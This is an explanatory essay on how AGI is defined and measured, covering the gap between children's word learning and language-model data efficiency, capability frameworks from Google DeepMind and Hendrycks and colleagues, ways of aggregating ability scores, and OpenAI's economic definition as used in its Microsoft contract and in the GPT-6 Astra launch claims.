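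Frank's paper asks whether each additional word teaches a child more than the last one did. It uses checklists on which parents had marked the words their children said, for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. The chance that a child says a word depends on the child's ability minus the word's difficulty, and ability grows with age $t$:

$$\theta(t) = \xi + \kappa \log(t/a_0) + \log H$$

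Here $\xi$ is the child's basic efficiency, $a_0$ is a reference age and $H$ is a constant for waking hours. The important term is $\kappa$. If it equals 1, each word heard counts the same at every age, and if it is above 1, words heard later count for more.

The estimates for $\kappa$ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Suppose a child has an even chance of saying a certain word at 20 months, and has heard about 10% more language by 22 months. The chance rises to 52% if $\kappa$ is 1 and to 74% if it is 11. Frank illustrates the change with a toddler who hears "book" thousands of times before saying it, and a preschooler who hears "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeats it the next day.

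Frank trained versions of GPT-2 on up to 24 million words of speech to children and tracked how well they predicted each word. Their values of $\kappa$ were around 1, both within one training run and across separate models trained on different amounts of text. This fits the scaling law, in which a data exponent of 0.3 means that every doubling of the data removes about 19% of the loss that more data could remove, whether the model has read a million words or a billion.

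If Frank is right, a total such as 200 million words covers a slow start and much faster learning later, so people would have no single sample efficiency, even for vocabulary. Frank suggests that learning speeds up because the brain matures and because children use the language they already have to work out new words. Simpler early input is an unlikely cause, since parents don't usually adjust their speech closely to a child's level, and training language models on simpler data first hasn't helped them.

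The study relied on parents' reports of what children said, so part of the acceleration could come from children getting better at speaking. It also compared saying a word with predicting it, which are different abilities. The models were small and trained on too little text for in-context learning to appear. A large model that can learn a new word from one sentence may also have started learning words faster, but only after training on far more words than any child encounters.

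### Spreading the cost over billions of uses

Patel doesn't think this inefficiency will stop AI from doing a great deal of office work. A person who had to read every public program on the code-sharing site GitHub before writing useful software would never be worth training, but a model that has to do so still is, because its owner can run many copies at once and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

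If a company spends $5 billion training a model that handles 50 billion sessions, training costs 10 cents a session. Suppose teaching the model one more skill takes another $2 million of expert data. That adds $2 per use if customers need the skill a million times, but $2,000 per use if they need it a thousand times. In the second case, sending an employee on a two-day course may be cheaper.

So the need for data matters least for common tasks and most for rare or changing ones. The LessWrong post similarly predicts that jobs would be automated rapidly even if models always needed 100 times as much data as people. People would keep an advantage only where automating the work costs more than their wages and the work changes faster than models can learn it. Patel counts software engineering among the jobs that regularly involve unfamiliar problems, and would bet that demand for human engineers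 will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

AI research may be such a case. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that models understand the transformer design through millions of tutorials, discussions and programs written by people. If an AI system invented a replacement, only a handful of documents would describe it, so the system might be worse at working with its own invention than with the transformer. Developers could generate a lot of practice material, but that would take time and computing power.

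Forethought expects this to slow progress without stopping it, partly because AI systems that do research could work on sample efficiency directly. A better learning method is likely to work in other fields too, just as one method was used to master both chess and Go. Patel says AI companies have the same plan for jobs that current training can't cover, but leaves open whether systems that learn so inefficiently can find such a method.

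## Scoring AGI by breadth of abilities: two frameworks

Two prominent frameworks for AGI grade a system by how well it performs, compared with people, across a wide range of mental tasks. The amount of data the system learned from doesn't affect its grade. Researchers at Google DeepMind published one framework in 2023, and 33 authors, including Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, published the other in 2025.

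### The Levels of AGI grid

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine earlier definitions of AGI and replaces the single threshold with a grid. The grid's two dimensions are performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (how many tasks it does that well). The ratings below date from September 2023.

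| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
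| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None yet |

From level 2 up, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for example, is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the bar higher than it looks, and almost everyone would fall short of Competent AGI. An average accountant is at the 50th percentile of accountants but probably can't translate Finnish or write software.

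A general system qualifies for a level by reaching it on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues decline to specify what share that is, except that it will probably be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. The choice of share can change a system's level. If a system reaches the skilled median on 85 of a benchmark's 100 tasks, it is a Competent AGI if the pass mark is 80% and an Emerging one if the pass mark is 90%.

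They don't list the tasks either. They describe a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding to, and they think a system is not an AGI at that level if testers can find tasks that people can typically do and it can't. This is in tension with a pass mark below 100%, which would allow a system to fail some tasks.

The first of Morris and colleagues' six principles is to judge capabilities, not processes. A system doesn't have to think like a person or be conscious. They point to the transformer, which works well without learning the way people do. They also argue that what a machine can do is easier to measure than whether it thinks, and more important for predicting its effects.

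The grid still includes learning, because its general column covers "metacognitive" tasks (those that involve managing one's own thinking), such as learning new skills. Morris and colleagues call this ability essential to generality because developers can't prepare a system for every possible use. This is close to Chollet's reasoning, and they cite his 2019 paper. But they leave open whether a system has to pass the metacognitive tasks to reach a level. If that isn't required, a system that can't learn anything new could still reach a level by doing well on the other tasks.

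### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

According to Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, a 2025 update of the paper still rated the best systems as Emerging. In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a more detailed plan. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions such as planning, problem solving and social cognition. They propose three steps:

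1. Give the system private tests of each faculty, which an independent party has checked.
2. Give the same tests, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education.
3. For each faculty, report the percentage of people the system outperforms.

The result is a profile of ten percentiles. The comparison group is also easier to beat than the skilled adults in the earlier grid.

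Burnell and colleagues think that a system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. Few people would meet that standard. If the faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would score above the median on all ten. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, one person in 11 would.

The paper's charts show invented systems because many of the tests didn't exist yet. The framework treats learning as a separate ability, but the paper lists it among the areas with large gaps in testing, along with metacognition, attention and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public contest to build the missing tests.

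Burnell and colleagues would test a whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together. They admit this is a little like deciding a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the harness raised one model's score from 62.7% to 99.9%, which suggests the problem is large.

### An educated adult in ten parts

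*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew partly out of Raymond Cattell's distinction between fluid and crystallized ability. Psychologists built the theory with factor analysis, inferring a small number of underlying abilities from which test scores rise and fall together across many people. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. Most major IQ tests now follow this structure.

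Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
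| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

A system earns these points by passing many small bars. In arithmetic, calculating with numbers of up to five digits earns one point and solving word problems earns another. Part of the reasoning score comes from Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver completes a visual pattern. A system gets no points for these puzzles if it scores below the human median, half the points from the median up to the 90th percentile, and full points from the 90th percentile up.

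Hendrycks and colleagues say that a typical graduate would not score 100, because full marks represent someone who has mastered everything on the list, including competition-level algebra. Aguilera Briones rates the definition highly for its precise reference group and the century of test-building behind it. Burnell and colleagues, however, say that existing efforts lack robust comparisons with human performance.

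Nobody seems to have published an official score for a 2026 model. As of August 2026, the project page kept by Hendrycks and colleagues gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd guesses that GPT-5.4 in a good harness would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but highly doubts that it would reach 100%. In November, One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. That judgement can't replace an official score, because it is based on trying the model on a few ambitious projects and on a different standard, which is being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer.

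### Remembering something for 48 hours

The zero for long-term memory storage is the most striking number in the table. To test this ability, an evaluator shows the system something new, gives it about 48 hours' worth of other experience, and then asks about the material in a new session. The material might be a 3,000-word story, a phone number, a set of faces with names, or an invented cipher that the system has to use again when given its name. In some tests, the delay is a week. In one, the user mentions a new body weight, and the system later has to use it, without a reminder, to calculate the user's body mass index.

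Language models fail these tests because in-context learning doesn't outlast the session. Developers often compensate by feeding the model very long inputs, such as an entire codebase. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They think relying on long inputs is expensive and fails on work that needs weeks of accumulated context. They suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

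It is unclear how a current system would score, because many now keep notes. A model that could read its notes from Tuesday could easily produce Tuesday's phone number on Thursday. The test rules disable external tools, such as internet search, but don't specify whether a notebook built into the product counts as a tool or as memory. Aguilera Briones finds that the definition also doesn't state whether performance that depends on prompting is enough. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* takes the strict view of GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games, objecting that "the learning dies with the run".

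### What an average can hide

Suppose three systems take the test. Forgetful scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on memory storage. Vague scores the same, except that it gets 10% on memory storage. Steady scores 70% on all ten abilities. The geometric mean in the table is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores.

| System | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetful | 90% | 0% | 0% |
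| Vague | 91% | 79% | 10% |
| Steady | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The average puts Forgetful 20 points ahead of Steady, even though Forgetful wouldn't remember its colleagues from one day to the next. Forgetful ranks last on the other two measures. Those two measures give different results for Vague because a single zero makes a geometric mean zero, while a very low score reduces it only moderately.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system just like Forgetful could score 90% despite a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. A system missing an ability can't reach 100%, since that requires full marks on all ten, but its average is misleading about how close it is.

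Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter total. It uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, $p$:

$$\mathrm{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$ and $n$ is the number of abilities. Setting $p$ to 1 gives the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, weak abilities count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at −1, and approaches the lowest score as $p$ keeps falling. Fourati averages the result over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1.

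| Model | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

(Fourati's average for GPT-5 is a point above the 57% in the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues.)

GPT-5's storage score is zero, so its geometric mean would normally be zero too. It is 16% because Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth of full marks, which keeps a single zero from reducing the whole mean to zero. The size of this replacement is arbitrary but strongly affects the scores. Replacing zeros with 1% instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean to about 39% and its total to about 36%.

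Fourati also imagines a GPT-6 that improves on GPT-5 only by scoring 30% on storage. Its ordinary average would be 3 points higher, but Fourati's total would rise from 24% to about 55%. Fourati considers this sensitivity a merit because fixing the worst weakness should bring the largest gain. But it also makes the total depend heavily on whether any ability scores zero, and a zero may partly reflect how the testers set the lowest bar.

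Fourati also notes, in support of GPT-5's 24%, that it is closer than 58% to the scores of about 10% to 18% that versions of the model got on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak evidence, because the two scales are unrelated. It is even weaker now that Claude Opus 5 has scored 90% on ARC-AGI-2, since Fourati's formula gives at most about 38% to any model that stores no lasting memories, even with full marks for everything else.

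Fourati considers a pure minimum too insensitive because it changes only when the weakest ability improves. But *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses a minimum, taking a system's worst result within each family of tests and granting a level only if every family passes its own threshold.

The argument for these stricter rules is that abilities depend on each other. Fourati cites the finding that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to the psychologists who study it. But a pattern across people needn't hold for machines, and GPT-5 doesn't fit it, with full marks in mathematics and none for storage.

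A better argument is that a missing ability can spoil a whole job, though how often it does depends on the job. A system that manages a six-month building project needs to remember earlier work, but one that translates correspondence one letter at a time hardly does. No single formula can be right for both, which is a good reason to publish ability profiles.

### Where learning counts, and for how much

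The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues measures learning mainly through memory storage, which is worth 10 points. The tests check whether a system retains something new, but they don't compare how many repetitions different systems need.

Another of the hundred points, which GPT-5 did not earn, comes much closer to measuring skill-acquisition efficiency. A system earns it by making fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The solver has to work out the sorting rule using only feedback on whether each choice was right, and the rule changes without warning. A slow learner makes more errors before finding each new rule, so the error count reflects how much feedback it needed.

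Burnell and colleagues count learning as one of ten faculties. They propose giving people and machines the same instructions and worked examples. This controls the experience test-takers get during the test, as the ARC puzzles do, but not what they already knew.

Neither framework accounts for how much experience a system needed to acquire its skills. If one system trained on 100 million words and another on 10 trillion, and they ended up with identical abilities, they would get the same grade under both frameworks, even though the first needed a hundred-thousandth of the data.

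For Morris and colleagues, this follows from judging capabilities rather than processes. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt tests that psychologists designed for people. These tests need a divisor less when people take them, because people with similar schooling have had a roughly equal chance to learn, which is Colvin's condition. Language models don't meet that condition.

Hendrycks and colleagues give reasoning 10 points, the same as every other ability, because they don't know which abilities matter most in a machine. On-the-spot reasoning, their counterpart to fluid ability, strongly predicts how people do on other tests, but it may not do so for AI. Their approach also has a practical advantage, since anyone with access to a model can try their tasks on it, while only its developer knows what it trained on.

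From the efficiency view, this score is flawed because developers can obtain much of it through training data. General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics supply 29 of GPT-5's 57 points, and Hendrycks and colleagues say models are strong in these areas because they draw on so much data. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Chollet made a similar complaint in 2026, saying that existing benchmarks test knowledge more than reasoning. To guard against models that have seen the answers, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions, and Burnell and colleagues want private tests. Neither precaution stops a company from training on millions of similar tasks, as happened with ARC's hidden puzzles.

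The objection is strong against the total score but weaker against the list of abilities. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but none of that gain came from memory storage, so the data and training OpenAI added between the two models didn't produce that ability. The efficiency tests would not have revealed this gap, because a system can finish every game in ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than a person and remember none of them the next day.

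Judging systems by their capabilities doesn't rule out measuring efficiency either. Learning an unfamiliar task in few attempts is itself a capability, and a tester can count the attempts without knowing how the system works. Morris and colleagues could add such a test to their benchmark and set its bar at the median number of attempts that people need. Systems would then get credit for learning quickly, but their scores still wouldn't account for the data used in pretraining.

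## OpenAI's economic definition of AGI and the claim made for GPT-6 Astra

Both of those frameworks compare AI systems with people on mental tasks, whereas OpenAI's best-known definition is about work. In its April 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Systems can meet this definition regardless of how much training they needed.

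OpenAI has used other wordings too. *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention work. But the Charter's version ended up in a contract with Microsoft, so its exact terms came to matter.

### What each part would take to measure

To measure autonomy, a tester could give a system complete jobs and count how often a person has to step in. Even small error rates can greatly reduce the share of long jobs a system finishes unaided. If a job has 100 steps and the system can't repair its own mistakes, it finishes about 37% of such jobs when it gets each step right 99% of the time, and about 90% when it gets each step right 99.9% of the time.

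The tester would also have to decide which interruptions count against the model's autonomy. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model fills in routine gaps itself but waits for the user's input on consequential decisions. A good employee does the same, so asking a question doesn't necessarily show a lack of autonomy.

"Outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans. A system that drafts better contracts than 60% of lawyers beats the typical lawyer, but not the specialist a large company would hire. The phrase also doesn't specify what counts as better. A slightly worse contract that arrives in two minutes and costs a dollar might suit many clients. Fortune (2025) paraphrases the definition as performing tasks as well as a person or better, which is a lower bar than outperforming people.

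The hardest part is "most economically valuable work", because the answer depends on how the evaluator adds up different kinds of work. Here is an invented economy with two kinds:

| Work | Share of hours | Share of wages | Share the system does better than people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk work | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| Hands-on work | 60% | 40% | 5% |

The system does 39% of all work measured by hours and 56% measured by wages, so it is an AGI only if work is measured by wages. The choice of measure doesn't matter under Fortune's paraphrase, which counts only cognitive tasks, but the Charter's definition isn't limited to those tasks.

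Wages also change once machines can do the work. Suppose competition from the system cuts what desk work earns by 90%, while pay for hands-on work stays the same. Desk work then makes up 13% of wages, and the system's share of all work falls from 56% to 16%. The system would no longer count as an AGI because it had lowered wages for the work it can do. An evaluator could prevent this by using wages from a fixed year.

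Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks whether anyone could measure this before companies use a system, or while laws and ethical concerns restrict its use. A system might diagnose illnesses better than doctors but earn nothing because only doctors have licences. Testing sample tasks avoids this problem. One such test, GDPval, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product, according to an EconoTimes (2026) article on Astra's test results. But even a perfect score wouldn't show that a system could do a whole job.

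### AGI as a contract term

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that it would license "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology.

The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the contract's definition, which matches the Charter's except that it refers to "a highly autonomous system" instead of "systems". If a company built a separate program for each of a thousand occupations, the programs together might meet the Charter's definition, but none of them would meet the contract's.

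A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly added a profit condition. According to The Decoder, which cites reporting by The Information, the agreement kept the Charter's test but also required systems that could earn early investors their maximum returns, about $100 billion. At the time OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft, in planning documents from early 2023, hoped to make a similar amount on its investment of about $13 billion.

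Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it depends on prices, competitors and costs as well as on what a system can do. If a competitor gave away an equally good model, OpenAI's system would lose much of its ability to make money without becoming any less capable. The condition also concerned the *ability* to generate profits, so the two companies could still have disagreed about a profit forecast.

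Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI. Fortune reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare this prematurely. OpenAI had a financial reason to do so, because it paid Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, according to Reuters, and those payments would essentially end once it reached AGI.

Under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced that month, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The revenue share would last until the panel verified such a declaration. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or at the end of 2030, whichever came first.

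A panel deals with the conflict of interest, but its members would still have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" meant. The two companies said in February 2026 that the contractual definition hadn't changed.

The panel never had to rule on a declaration under those terms. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced another amendment, under which payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Decoder conclude that the AGI clause is gone.

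| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Sales of OpenAI's models to developers through other cloud companies | Restricted until AGI | Allowed |

Before the amendment, Reuters compared the old clause with catastrophe bonds, which insurers use to pass on the risk of events such as hurricanes. Early bonds had vague terms, and one dispute over a 2008 hurricane took five years to resolve. Later bonds increasingly used triggers that anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a named location. Buyers of experimental drugs similarly tie payments to approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a calendar date and a cap,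 which are simpler still.

Altman has said that OpenAI no longer makes deals that stop at AGI, because he expects it soon. Amazon's recent investment may be an exception, since Reuters cites a report that part of it could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, four months after the clause disappeared. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might look back on this period as when AGI arrived, and added, "I think it might be about this model." He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

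Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* has a more direct quote from Brockman: "For me personally, I do think we're there". But he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI's launch materials did not claim that it had.

Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that a few days earlier Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term". OpenAI's published principles had already moved in this direction. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the April version focused less on a future AGI than the Charter did, and more on the present.

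Much of the attention went to ARC-AGI-3, where Astra matched the human baseline with OpenAI's harness but not with the standard one. OpenAI put the 99.9% score in the opening lines of its announcement. Business Standard called the test "the number to watch", and on launch day the software developer Simon Willison singled out the score as the most impressive (Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*).

This was odd evidence for a claim about AGI in OpenAI's sense, because abstract grid games have little in common with most paid work. The evidence fits ARC Prize's definition much better, but ARC Prize wrote on the same day that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the test in March, it had warned that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI.

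Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist and well-known critic of AI hype, was more positive than usual about Astra. In passages from "Hot take on GPT-6 Astra" that gleem quotes in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, he says that multiple reports suggest "a genuine advance". He also finds it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic world models, an approach he had advocated for nearly a decade. These models are explicit descriptions of objects and rules, like the notes Astra kept on its games. Marcus's remarks are about how Astra works, which isn't part of either OpenAI's or ARC Prize's definition of AGI.

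Some critics objected to the numbers themselves. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft of the announcement gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which later became 99.9%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, attribute such changes to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests with small adjustments to get the highest score. The 1.3-point difference doesn't affect whether Astra is AGI, and it may only reflect a different effort setting. ARC Prize's results include 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at high effort, and OpenAI says it reports the best score at any effort.

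### The missing measure of paid work

As EconoTimes notes, OpenAI's announcement included no GDPval score for Astra. It did include several other tests that resemble office work:

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic office tasks | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Business processes with many steps | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |

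These are real gains, especially on AutomationBench, and Astra also cut the time per OSWorld task from about 75 minutes to 40. Business Standard describes the gains as progress mainly towards autonomy. But OpenAI's tables compare Astra only with other models, so they can't show whether it outperforms people. A score of 41.4% would be poor, for example, if skilled office workers got 95%.

The testing company Artificial Analysis ran its own version of GDPval, GDPval-AA v2. Live Science reports that Astra ranked significantly lower on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced. Artificial Analysis's overall index put the two about level, at 61.2 for Astra and 60.9 for Sol. These rankings also compare models with each other. They mean the case for Astra as AGI under the Charter rested on very little evidence about work, though they don't refute Brockman.

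### Two imagined systems

Suppose a company trains a system called Workhorse on 100 trillion words and millions of practice tasks. Without supervision, it does 70% of paid work better than the people who do it. It needs 10,000 worked examples to learn anything new.

Another company builds Apprentice, which knows about as much as a ten-year-old. It learns any skill from as few examples as a person with the same knowledge would need, and remembers what it learns. It can't yet do any paid job.

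| Definition | Workhorse | Apprentice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | AGI | Not AGI |
| ARC Prize's definition | Not AGI | AGI |
| Chollet's 2019 formula | Lower score | Higher score |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | AGI only with full marks on all ten abilities | Not AGI |

The disagreement in the first two rows is about labels, and it could remain even if everyone agreed on exactly what both systems can do.

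Apprentice could meet the Charter's definition fairly quickly, though. Its owner could send one copy to learn accounting, another to learn law and so on, for as long as a person would need to train. The owner could then copy the trained accountant for every office. Together, the copies might do most paid work within 15 or 20 years, and they would count as AGI under the Charter's plural wording. More training of the same kind would give Workhorse more skills but wouldn't make it a faster learner. So someone who cares only about AI's effect on jobs still has a reason to watch learning efficiency.

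### When effects matter more than learning

A government planning unemployment benefits needs to know what AI systems can do and what they cost to run, and a hospital choosing a diagnostic system needs to know its error rate. Neither needs to know how much data a system learned from.

The same is true of many safety limits. An attack on a power grid would do the same damage however many examples the attacker had learned from. OpenAI has a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which Fried describes as the potential to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first model OpenAI judged to have reached it. The company delayed the release for more testing and limited the most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

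These are good arguments for bars, but not for the Charter's bar in particular. The cybersecurity threshold works because it names one dangerous ability that testers can look for, and it doesn't mention AGI. In the Charter, OpenAI pledged to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, typically once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. To apply that pledge, people would have to agree on the odds of a project reaching a bar they can't yet measure.

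Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, notes that the US government's pre-release review of models like Astra is voluntary and that Europe has no check before release. A legislator who wanted a compulsory check would probably do better to specify particular abilities than to write "AGI" into the law and leave courts to define it.

According to Reuters, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has called declarations of AGI "senseless benchmark hacking" and suggested 10% growth in the world economy as the real test. Growth at that rate would be easy to notice, since it would double the economy in a little over seven years. But growth figures arrive late and wouldn't show which system caused the growth, so the test is little help in deciding whether to release a particular model.

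A test of skills at release can also miss safety risks that develop later. Apprentice would pass a cybersecurity check in January because it knew nothing about hacking, but it might be dangerous by the following year. If a system can learn quickly after release, testers need to either measure how quickly it learns or keep testing it.

### Work that nobody has prepared for

ARC Prize accepts that automating most valuable work is a useful goal but calls it "an incorrect measure of intelligence", based on Chollet's argument that developers can raise a system's skill by training it on more data. ARC Prize instead asks whether a system can adapt to problems that its developers did not anticipate.

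Workhorse's score on the day of the test doesn't predict whether it will still be an AGI under the Charter as work changes. Suppose 5% of paid work is replaced by new kinds of work each year, and few of the new tasks come with 10,000 examples. Without retraining, Workhorse would go from doing 70% of paid work to less than half in seven years, and would no longer meet the Charter's definition.

The company could retrain Workhorse every year, which would be worth the money for common tasks, and much of the economy could run that way. But Workhorse would then need its developers' help to keep up with new work. If a new disease appears and doctors have seen only 30 cases, the company can't get the other 9,970 examples Workhorse needs in time, however much it spends. Apprentice, once it had trained as a doctor, could learn from the 30.

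This is a strong argument for caring about efficiency in principle, but it is less clear that existing tests of efficiency predict performance on unfamiliar work. Astra scored eight times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness, yet ranked lower than Sol on GDPval-AA v2. That is only one pair of models, and defenders of efficiency can fairly reply that GDPval covers established occupations, for which companies can prepare. A better test would give several models a kind of paid work that had just emerged and check whether their ARC-AGI-3 scores predicted their performance.

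### A bar set at human learning

ARC Prize also defines AGI by a bar, which it sets at human learning efficiency, so its disagreement with OpenAI is about what the bar should measure.

In its statement on Astra, ARC Prize words the definition more strictly than in the earlier version, as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". "Any" is a much higher standard than the Charter's "most", because a system would fail with a single exception, such as a skill that depends on a sense of smell. No individual person meets this standard, since nobody can learn every skill that other people have learned.

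The definition also requires choosing which human to compare with. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize chose the median player among those who finished each level. Nobody has made that choice for most skills, and it would affect the comparison a lot. For example, the number of lessons someone needs to learn Finnish depends heavily on whether they already speak Estonian.
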